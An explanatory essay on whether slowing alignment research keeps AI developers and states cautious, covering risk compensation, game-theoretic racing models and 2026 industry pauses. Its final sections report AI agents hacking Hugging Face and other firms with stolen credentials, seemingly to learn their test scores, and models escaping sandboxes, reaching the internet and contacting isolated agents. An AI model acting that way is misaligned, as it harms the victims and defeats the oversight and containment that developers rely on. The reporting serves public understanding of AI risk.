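# Slowing alignment research to keep AI developers and states cautious

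## The argument that unsolved alignment restrains the AI race

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build or use them intend. Developers train a modern AI system, a large neural network, on text and on feedback about its behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot tell from the trained network what it will do in a situation they never tried. Alignment research is the technical work on methods for making systems behave as intended and for finding out whether they do.

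Some people who worry about AI suspect that part of alignment research does harm, although many see the research as an obvious good. AI companies and states are racing to improve their systems because their rivals are doing the same, and the fear of building something uncontrollable may be one of the few things that slow them. Research that removes this fear could also remove their caution. One proposal is therefore to hold back some alignment research, by not doing it, delaying it or keeping the results private, so that companies and states stay careful.

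### Accidents and misuse

Researchers use "alignment" in several senses. In the narrow sense, called intent alignment, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such a system can still misread an instruction or know too little about the world, just as a human assistant who is working for you might book the wrong train because she misheard the date. An assistant who picks the train that pays her a commission is not working for you, and getting better at her job would only make the trouble worse. The definition also doesn't require the operator to want anything good, so a system fully aligned with a dictator would serve the dictator.

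A developer has reason to fear deploying a powerful system without intent alignment. Many current alignment methods depend on people judging what the system produces, which works for a rude answer but works badly for a plan or a body of code too intricate for any reviewer to follow. A system with aims of its own could pass the checks and act on those aims later, once it had access to money and machines. The consequences range from lawsuits and lost customers for the developer to a permanent loss of human control over the system. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task), Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that anyone could then simply switch the system off. He points to Facebook and X, which would be hard to turn off even if they did society more harm than good, because powerful interests have grown up around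 them.

Accident risk is the chance of a catastrophe that nobody intended, above all loss of control over a misaligned system. In misuse, the system causes a catastrophe because somebody asked it to. Nielsen's example is a doomsday cultist who requests a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Governments tend to have another misuse in mind, in which a rival state builds the most capable system first, keeps it under control, and uses it to dominate everybody else.

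Alignment research lowers the risk of accidents, but it may do little about misuse, or even add to it, since a more reliable system is also more useful to people who want to do harm. Developers train systems to refuse harmful requests, but Nielsen thinks these safeguards are unstable. He cites a 2023 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. A person who mainly fears accidents and a person who mainly fears misuse can therefore disagree about whether the same alignment result is good news.

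### The argument and the reply

In March 2026 a reader of *AI Safety Needs Startups*, a post in favour of for-profit safety companies, answered that the difficulties of building AI, misalignment included, look more and more like an important brake. Give a laboratory a new alignment technique, the reader expected, and it will race harder and keep its risk where it was. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

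1. Fear of accidents makes AI developers and states go slower than they otherwise would.
2. Alignment progress reduces that fear faster than it reduces the total danger.
3. The time gained would go to something worth having, such as agreements between rivals or work on harder safety problems.
4. So some alignment research should wait.

An example with invented numbers shows what premise 2 requires. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an accident at 10% and the chance of ruinous misuse at another 10%, and new research then lowers the accident figure to 2%. The total risk falls from roughly 20% to roughly 12%, or by two fifths. If the developer is cautious only because of accidents, its reason for caution falls by four fifths.

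Nielsen gives one reason to expect this pattern. He argues that superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it would give anyone, whether or not people keep control of it, so alignment work reduces certain risks while making the dangerous technology commercially workable sooner. He calls alignment work market-supplied safety because the market provides it, while badly undersupplying efforts to keep easy recipes for mass destruction from spreading. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives another reason, arguing that solving the problems leaders understand brings deployment forward while the problems they do not understand remain unsolved.

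Nielsen's account does not depend on fear. A developer may not release a misaligned system because it is afraid of the system, or because the system is not useful enough to sell, since few customers will pay for an agent that doesn't do what they tell it to. Alignment progress removes both obstacles. But if uselessness is the main one, every company already has a commercial reason to remove it, and a handful of cautious researchers who stop work will not keep it in place for long.

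Even someone who grants all three premises needs one thing more to reach the conclusion. The research that waits would have made systems safer at any given speed, and the time gained has to be worth more than that loss. The reply presses on this point, and on each premise in turn:

1. Money, national rivalry and a taste for building drive the race, and fear of accidents does little to slow it.
2. Alignment progress reduces the chance of an accident at whatever speed developers choose, and they will not spend the whole gain on going faster.
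3. Rivals would probably waste the extra time, and both agreements and harder problems call for knowledge that alignment research supplies.
4. So the research should go on, and holding it back mainly makes accidents more likely.

Another reader of the startup post wrote that laboratories do not seem to use their access to alignment research to justify racing, and that if AI stopped making obvious mistakes, a pause would at most lose some public support.

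If that is right and fear has no effect on speed, the argument for holding back fails at premise 1. Alignment progress then doesn't speed up AI development, so any reduction in accident risk is a net benefit. If fear does slow people down, the reply still holds if the safety gain outweighs the lost caution. The two sides therefore disagree at least as much about how much caution alignment progress removes as about whether it removes any.

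A commenter under Wei Dai's post distrusted the form of the argument, which is that we should not make something straightforwardly better because other people will respond badly. The stock answer to such arguments is that good things are good. The rejoinder in the same thread was that people who advance AI capabilities can use this answer too, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe, and more capable AI also does its harm partly through other people's decisions to deploy it too early. The rejoinder seems right, but it shows only that the stock answer is not enough to settle the matter. That still requires knowing how strongly developers and states respond to a change in danger.

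### Stopping the research or changing its order

People who accept the argument can draw different conclusions from it. In the strong version, alignment research should stop, or at least its results should stay private, while the race continues. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* uses the term "individual withdrawal" for a personal form of this, in which people worried about AI stay out of the field or don't publish their alignment research for fear of bringing powerful AI nearer. The essay opposes the practice and judges nearly every form of it highly counterproductive.

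The weak version keeps the research but changes its priorities. It might start with problems whose solution would not hasten deployment, or put governance ahead of technical work. *We're all in this together* takes the second approach. It argues that under current institutions, nobody anywhere who solved alignment could be expected to bring about a good outcome, so the aim should be a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It also argues that China could join such a ban, because its leaders, like American leaders, do not want to die.

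The weak version, which would only change the order of research, is much easier to defend. It requires that some alignment research does more harm by reducing caution than good by preventing accidents, and that the people doing it have something better to work on in the meantime. Stopping the field would require the harm to outweigh the good for alignment research in general.

Both versions differ from slowing AI capabilities directly, which many supporters of alignment research also want. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort towards that kind of restraint, but grants that the available measures could be a bad trade-off even while significant misalignment risk remains. *Against Racing to AGI* lists damage to the prospects of technical safety research among the harms of a race between states. On that view, the race should be opposed partly to give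 alignment research time to succeed. Pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety progress allows, gives developers more safety knowledge at each step than holding back alignment research would. Holding back the research relies on developers' fear to compensate for the missing knowledge.

### The same premise from the racer's side

In *Want to win the AGI race?*, published on 29 March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner advised anyone worried about China reaching AGI first to solve alignment. He shared that worry and did not want the United States to slow down. He feared that the resulting burst of economic and scientific growth could give China a decisive advantage and spread authoritarian rule across the world.

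Aschenbrenner predicted that the public, which had started to notice AI, would respond to further scares clumsily but intensely, as in early 2020, when the United States went from ignoring covid to locking down within weeks. He argued that no company would then get away with deploying a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as no drug maker could win approval for a medicine with that risk. Even without fear of extinction, a company could hardly deploy a system across the whole economy unless it could ensure that the system obeyed the law. But the alignment methods of the time relied on human supervision, which fails once a system's work is too advanced for its supervisors to judge. He concluded that the ability to align AGI could well be what limited its deployment, and that a solution would have to be clear enough for a broad consensus to accept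 it as safe.

The post and the argument for holding back both start from the premise that unsolved alignment keeps AGI out of use. If so, anyone who wants AGI in use should solve alignment, and anyone who wants it kept out of use has a reason not to. Aschenbrenner also wondered in a footnote whether valuable alignment techniques would become trade secrets, in which case companies would withhold results for profit, not to keep anyone cautious.

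His agreement lends the premise some support, because he had no interest in preserving the restraint. The support is limited because he was predicting how boards, regulators and newspapers would react when they had barely begun to do so. He also had a reason to put the claim strongly, since he wanted to persuade people who cared about winning to spend money on safety. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, his later essay still argues that the United States must win and that aligning superhuman systems is difficult, probably doable and worth a lot of resources. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* makes a commercial version of the argument, predicting that the acceleration of AI will stall unless somebody mitigates the risks. Its model is the $300 billion cybersecurity industry, which it credits with enabling the internet economy. The article is also meant to persuade,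 since it addresses founders who might start safety companies.

### Moral hazard and risk compensation

The question of whether safer systems make developers bolder is a version of an old question in insurance. Lin (2013), in a law review article on climate engineering, describes moral hazard in insurance as the tendency of coverage to weaken people's incentive to prevent a loss. For example, a shopkeeper insured against theft may leave the door unlocked. The effect occurs only if he responds to incentives, controls the precautions, and expects the payout to make up for his loss. Money only partly makes up for an injury, so an insured driver still has a reason to drive carefully.

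Moral hazard in this strict sense requires two parties with different interests, one who chooses the risk and one who bears the harm. Risk compensation requires only one party, who behaves more dangerously because something has become safer, as when a driver with a seat belt goes faster. The driver trades safety for speed, which can cancel some, all or more than all of the seat belt's safety benefit. Lin notes that the size of this effect depends largely on how much people value safety relative to what they could trade it for.

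Climate researchers have argued for years over whether studying ways to cool the planet artificially weakens the will to cut emissions. *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard* found at least eight uses of the term "moral hazard" in their literature. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call the term a misnomer for geoengineering because there is no insurer and insured. They prefer to say that a remedy crowds out prevention. They consider the effect real but deny that it is a reason to avoid or limit the research. Those who would continue alignment work take a similar position.

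An AI developer that speeds up because its systems have become safer is partly engaging in risk compensation, since it would suffer from a loss of control like everyone else. Its behavior is also partly moral hazard, because its owners collect the profits of speed while the public bears most of the harm from an accident. Financial penalties could address only the moral hazard. Insurers keep employers careful by charging more to those with poor safety records, and liability law might do something similar to AI companies for accidents small enough for them to pay for. But penalties would not slow a developer that already takes into account all the harm a catastrophe would do and still prefers to move fast.

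People who hold back alignment research leave a danger in place because they expect it to frighten others into caution. If the others race anyway, the accidents will harm a public that had no say in the choice and probably never heard of it. Those who held back would also be harmed, unlike a shopkeeper whose insurance covers his losses. But they would bear only a tiny share of the harm, no insurer monitors what they do, and after an accident it would be very hard to show that research nobody did, or nobody published, would have prevented it.

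## When a shared danger makes rivals stop

The argument for slowing alignment research assumes that fear of accidents makes developers slow down. But a frightened developer may still race, because if it stops while its rival continues, it loses customers and the rival's system may still destroy them both. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange before presenting a mathematical model of when two such rivals stop. Fudenberg and Koh, both economists, think the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

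### The stopping condition

In the model, which dates from July 2026, two firms develop the same technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. While at least one firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The most extreme disaster the model is meant to cover is a loss of control over AI.

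The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Here it depends on the leading firm's progress and drops to zero once both firms have stopped, though they keep earning money from what they have already built. A firm can trigger the disaster only by advancing to a certain level of technology, which is unknown.

A firm whose rival has already stopped wants to continue as long as the proportional increase in profit from advancing exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if another month of development would raise its profits by 3% from then on, the firm goes ahead if the month carries a 1% chance of ending those profits, but stops if the chance is 5%. The firm's impatience doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss both apply to the same future profits. Because the firm cares only about its own profits, it stops later than the public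 would want.

While its rival is still advancing, a firm that has not reached this stopping point wants to continue whatever the rival does next. Past that point, it wants to stop only if the rival stops too. Stopping alone doesn't remove the hazard, because the hazard depends on the leader. It also leaves the firm's technology at a standstill while the rival's progress reduces the firm's profits.

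One of the paper's examples shows how lopsided the choice can be. Write α for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, λ for the hazard rate and r for the rate at which the firm discounts future income. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three values for a firm level with its rival, per unit of its current profit:

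- If both stop now, the firm gets 1/r, which is 10.
- If both race forever, it gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), which is about 1.18.
- If it stops and its rival never does, it gets 1/(r + λ + β), which is about 0.74.

Both firms would much rather stop together than race. Each would still rather race than stop alone.

The two firms can solve this problem if each sees at once when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped at the stopping point will stop too, because the hazard now outweighs its gain. The rival can work this out beforehand, so it can safely stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium, where neither firm could do better by changing only its own strategy, the leading firm goes no further than the stopping point. A higher hazard makes that point come earlier.

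Competition for market share can make rivals stop much later, though. In another example, firms stop after about 1.0 units of time if they split the market evenly no matter what they do, but may continue for about 3.5 if their share depends on who is ahead.

So with good information the premise holds, and fear does make the firms stop. The model also supports the worry that safer technology could leave everyone worse off. Suppose α is 0.5 and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and climbs exponentially, at a rate of 0.4 per unit of progress. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, after 2.3 units of time, and by then the chance that disaster has struck is 53%. Now suppose research halves the hazard at every level of technology. The firms again continue until it reaches 0.5, which takes 4.0 units of time, and the chance of disaster by then rises to 63%. The added risk from going further outweighs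 the safety gain. This result depends on the hazard climbing steadily. If the hazard instead stayed low and flat until a sharp rise that every firm could see coming, making the flat part safer would simply save lives.

### Slow news and low trust

In a real race, firms do not learn immediately when the other has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind its rival during the delay, while the hazard continues. If the average delay is long enough, stopping first is never in a firm's interest. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, but there are also equilibria in which both stop.

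In the example above, the critical average delay is (λ − α + β)/(rα), or 15 units of time, even though disaster arrives after one unit on average. With a delay that long, news would arrive before the disaster only about one time in sixteen. A firm would just about accept those odds because stopping together is worth much more than racing. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the critical delay falls to 7 units. So when a technology is less dangerous, detection must be quicker to keep rivals from racing.

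Faster news creates a new temptation to stop second. Each firm wants proof that its rival has stopped before it gives up its own progress, so both continue past the stopping point. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in the news, since a firm that waits gains only the extra progress it makes before the news arrives.

Trust matters more than speed of detection. In the last version of the model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or belongs to a type that never stops, whatever the danger. The paper calls this type "crazy", but a developer who sincerely believed the technology was harmless would behave the same way. Two rational firms can then stop either by settling on a common date or by one going first and hoping the other follows.

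If trust is low, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping together and never stopping are both equilibria. If trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

Faster detection does not always help two firms that have little trust in each other. Suppose each gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational, with the other numbers as before. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still stop on an agreed date. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, the agreement fails because each firm loses too little by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped. Stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping first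 is worth the risk. An 8% chance can be enough only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example.

The greater the danger, the less firms need to trust each other to stop. In the example with instant news, the chance that the rival is rational must be at least about 5% when the hazard is 1, and about 13% when it is 0.6. But if trust is still too low, a higher hazard only brings the disaster sooner. Someone who holds back alignment research to keep rivals afraid is betting that each rival shares the fear and believes the others do too.

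### When stopping does not end the danger

The July model mostly assumes that a technology is dangerous only while somebody is advancing it, but a misaligned system already in use might stay dangerous for as long as it runs. In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh sketch a case in which risk persists after both firms have stopped. In that case, a firm stops when its proportional gain from advancing is at most λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises as the technology advances.

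A higher background hazard now has the opposite effect, making the firm more willing to continue. Suppose a further year of progress would raise profits by 15%, the discount rate is 5% a year, and the hazard rises by two percentage points a year. With a background hazard of 5% a year, the right-hand side is 0.02/0.10, or 20%, which exceeds the 15% gain, so the firm stops. If the background hazard is 15%, the right-hand side is 0.02/0.20, or 10%, so the firm goes on. Its expected future profits are smaller, so it loses less by taking a little extra risk. The authors call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

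When risk is lasting, firms hold back according to how much worse the next step would make things. This complicates the case for slowing alignment research. Leaving alignment unsolved might make each further step more frightening, which would slow the race, or it might make every existing system more dangerous, which would prolong it.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published a second model in September, the month in which Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Firms can now slow down, pause and start again, and the danger depends on how far they have outrun safety. The letters α and β keep the meaning they had in the example above. The rest of the model has three parts:

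- Capability is the total development a firm has done. The firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed).
- The safety threshold is the highest capability that carries no risk. It rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The authors give the state of alignment research as an example of what it could stand for.
- The hazard rate is λ while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. A pause does not end the danger until the threshold has caught up.

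α must also be larger than β, so that both firms earn more when they advance together. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, an "effective hazard" replaces λ. This is the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.

Two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold can either race, advancing at speed 1 forever, or pace, following the threshold at speed g without any risk. Their profits grow at rate α − β if they race and g(α − β) if they pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but also adds a hazard of λ. When λ is smaller than the extra growth, racing is worth more than pacing. A promise to pace would not hold in this case, because a firm that breaks away alone can never fall behind its rival and can therefore secure at least the value of a joint race.

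Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races no matter what. The leader can slow to the threshold's speed until the rival draws level. Its choice does not change the rival's speed, so β drops out of the comparison. By slowing down, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in growth and avoids a hazard of λ. When λ is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if the rival never does, so all-out racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

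These two comparisons divide the possibilities into three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or equals either, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the start. That loss of under 2% is enough to keep the race going. If the rival responds by pacing, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away.

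Below the lower cutoff, threats do not help. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent racing is then the only outcome when two firms start level at the threshold and discount the future heavily enough, even if each remembers everything the other has done.

### A worked example

If α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is constant, the lower cutoff is 1 − g and the upper cutoff is 2(1 − g). A hazard of 0.4 means roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster within one unit of time.

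| Hazard λ | Safety speed g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | λ/(1 − g) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | racing only |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.33 | racing or pacing |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | pacing only |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | racing only |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | racing or pacing |

In the first three rows, the technology is equally dangerous and only the speed of safety progress changes. At g = 0.5, a firm that paces gives up half its speed, and it would rather take the risk. At g = 0.9, it gives up only a tenth, which is worth it to avoid a one-in-three chance of ruin. Faster safety progress therefore strengthens restraint, because firms lose less speed by pacing.

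The fourth row is the case that supporters of holding back have in mind. Safety progress is as fast as in the third row, but the hazard above the threshold has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05. This eightfold reduction makes disaster possible, because firms that would have paced and faced no risk now race. They face a hazard of 0.05 per unit of time for as long as the race lasts, and a race that never ends eventually leads to disaster.

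Safety research could both lower the hazard and speed up the threshold. With a constant hazard, the ratio λ/(1 − g) decides the outcome. Only racing can be sustained if the ratio is below α − β, which is 1 here, and only pacing if it is above α, which is 2. So research makes pacing easier to sustain if it raises this ratio. Suppose it halves λ from 0.4 to 0.2. To keep the ratio at 0.8, it must also halve 1 − g, which takes g from 0.5 to 0.75. If g reaches 0.8, the ratio rises to 1, and the firms move from the first row of the table to the last, where pacing is just possible even though the technology is less dangerous.

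More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain, for any hazard of the kind they allow. But faster safety progress can't always prevent a race. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches full speed, because the danger stays small for a long time when racing only slightly outpaces safety.

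### What the model implies for holding back

Applying any of this to holding back alignment research is an inference. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given and assume both firms know the hazard. Nobody in their models decides how much alignment research to do or whether to publish it.

If the inference is sound, the effect of slowing alignment research depends largely on which quantity the research changes. The authors suggest that the safety threshold, g, can stand for the state of alignment research, in which case holding back lowers g and weakens restraint. With a hazard of 0.4, slowing safety progress so that g is 0.5 instead of 0.9 would move the firms from a situation where only pacing is stable to one where only racing is. Holding back would help only if the research made an overreaching system less likely to cause disaster while doing little to raise the level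 of capability that people can handle. Some research may fit that description, but it is a narrower category than alignment research as a whole.

Nielsen argues that alignment research makes AI commercially workable sooner. If so, it may also raise α, and therefore both cutoffs. In the second row of the table, raising α from 2 to 2.4 lifts the lower cutoff from 0.3 to 0.42, just above the hazard of 0.4, so pacing collapses even though the technology is just as dangerous. This is a better argument for holding back alignment research than the argument from fear, although companies would still do such research themselves.

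Pacing can also fail if capability is already too far above the threshold. With a hazard of 0.4 and the discount rate of 3 from the paper's own examples, two evenly matched firms prefer racing forever to waiting once they are about 0.03 units above the threshold at g = 0.7, or about 0.10 units at g = 0.9. (One unit is what a firm covers at full speed in one unit of time.) Withholding alignment research would slow the threshold's rise and widen this gap, so firms that kept advancing could pass the point at which stopping still seems worthwhile to them.

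The least realistic assumption is probably that firms know the hazard. A firm's fear depends on how large it believes the hazard is. In the third row of the table the true hazard is 0.4, but a firm that estimated it at 0.05 would race as if it were in the fourth row. Leaving alignment unsolved would not correct that mistake. Research into whether systems behave as intended might correct it, so such research could raise the perceived hazard even while other alignment research lowered the true one.

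The September model has only two firms, and each loses only its profit in a disaster. The authors note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace. That would lower the cutoffs without changing how they respond to λ and g.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that a capability produces profit and risk only after deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

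With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3, a hazard of λ = 0.4 and g = 0.7, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.17 units of time. Raising the hazard to 0.5 extends this to about 0.46, so greater danger can make up for poorer information. Keeping the hazard at 0.4 and raising g to 0.75 extends it nearly as much, to about 0.40, without making anyone less safe.

A shorter lag would also help directly. The authors suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems. For someone who wants rivals to restrain each other, this has an advantage over holding back research because it works without leaving any danger in place.

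### How strong the incentive to race might be

Neither of these models estimates what AI developers stand to gain from speed. Gan attempts such an estimate for three laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (working paper, November 2026). The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

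Gan measures the incentive by how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time, before a laboratory accepts the delay. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound all three laboratories to the share that maximised their joint payoff, they would accept the delay with a reduction of 0.25%, so the threshold is 33 times as high in a race.

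Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing hurdle. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

In the model, racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory still decides for itself but speed no longer affects who wins. The laboratories then cut capability research to 0.33% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. Shared danger alone would therefore slow these laboratories sharply, but the prize for winning outweighs it.

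These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, and calculates how strong the contest must be for them to choose that share. The 8.3% is the incentive that would explain such a reckless race, if one happened. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the figure drops to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The method breaks down when that chance is below roughly 12%, because impatience and the uncounted share of the danger would already push the laboratories past the assumed speed.

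One frightened laboratory can do little by itself. If it alone adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three.

Gan's model includes a measure of how productive safety research is, so it also gives a rough test of holding that research back. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the racing laboratories speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their old speed. Across the improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. When safety research becomes a quarter less productive, the laboratories also speed up, raising their share to the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe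 climbs to 89%.

In Gan's model, delay is valuable only because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. If knowledge builds more slowly, each month of waiting removes less danger, and if it builds very fast, little danger is left to remove. Laboratories therefore speed up in both cases. Gan's baseline happens to be close to the point where a month of delay is worth most to a racing laboratory, so different starting numbers could make one of the two effects disappear. A result that depends less on the baseline is that with no safety learning at all, neither racing laboratories nor laboratories under a common rule would slow down, because waiting would only prolong their exposure to the danger.

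## Whether fear has slowed AI developers and governments

Most of the evidence on whether a shared danger makes real developers and states stop comes from the second half of 2026. In those months, AI systems broke into several organisations' computers, and the companies that built them said they wanted to slow down.

### The halt assumption

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let anyone else deploy it, while a safety problem they understand looks unsolved. One reader called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it, writing that alignment problems were visibly unsolved and the big decision-makers were not moving to halt AI development. The reader's example was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later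 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

The timing is right, since Grok's posts appeared on 8 July and the Defense Department announced the contract on 14 July. But the sum was a maximum, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts with the same maximum. The episode shows that a developer could fail very publicly and still be a government supplier. It is weaker evidence about the fear of losing control of AI, because an offensive chatbot embarrasses its maker but does not suggest that nobody could switch it off.

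Another reader doubted the assumption, arguing that people can be very good at overlooking obvious problems when they have an incentive to. If so, explaining a danger to leaders more clearly might not slow them either.

Wei Dai's claim was also about deploying models, whereas the sceptic asked why nobody was halting their development. A company can keep a faulty model from its customers and go on training the next one, so Wei Dai could be right about deployment even if the race hardly slowed. The sceptic did allow that leaders' threshold for concern might change, and in July 2026 leaders had a reason to change it.

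### The Hugging Face attack and the August pauses

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers. METR, the testing organisation, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they would be scored on the test they were taking.

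Other developers soon disclosed similar breaches. KTVU reports that Anthropic's systems had hacked three organisations, which Anthropic discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and that Meta's Muse had hacked one company. Google disclosed in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* had made inquiries, that its Gemini system had broken into three companies in May.

OpenAI and Anthropic then delayed several pieces of work. In the table below, pretraining is the stage of training in which a model acquires general abilities from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning is the stage in which it practises tasks and receives a reward for doing them well.

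| When in 2026 | Developer | What it delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for deployment | Two weeks | An unreleased model's escape |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | An unreleased model's escape |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security |
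| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; successor released 17 November | The model's conduct on tasks |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Alignment and security |

Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI did so because an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where a developer runs a system it doesn't yet trust. OpenAI gave the length of the pause and the restart date in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and said it had also halted cyber evaluations run with outside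 parties.

When a model escapes, its developer has reason to fear the model's unrequested behaviour, the security flaw in its own network, a possible lawsuit from the victim, and press coverage. OpenAI eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, so it had ample reason to worry about lawsuits and its reputation. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these fears influenced it.

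The August pauses did not delay OpenAI's next flagship model for long. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run and 44 days after announcing the Hugging Face attack. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model its most aligned and described a new test, prompted by the attack, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, attacked unauthorised targets 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did so.

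OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, shortly before a launch it wanted to succeed. Even so, the order of events fits Wei Dai's worry quite well. A failure that everyone could understand led to a pause, and the company then found a way to measure the failure and released a model that passed.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company suspended training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

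OpenAI's work during those 11 days suggests what it feared. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting systems down. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

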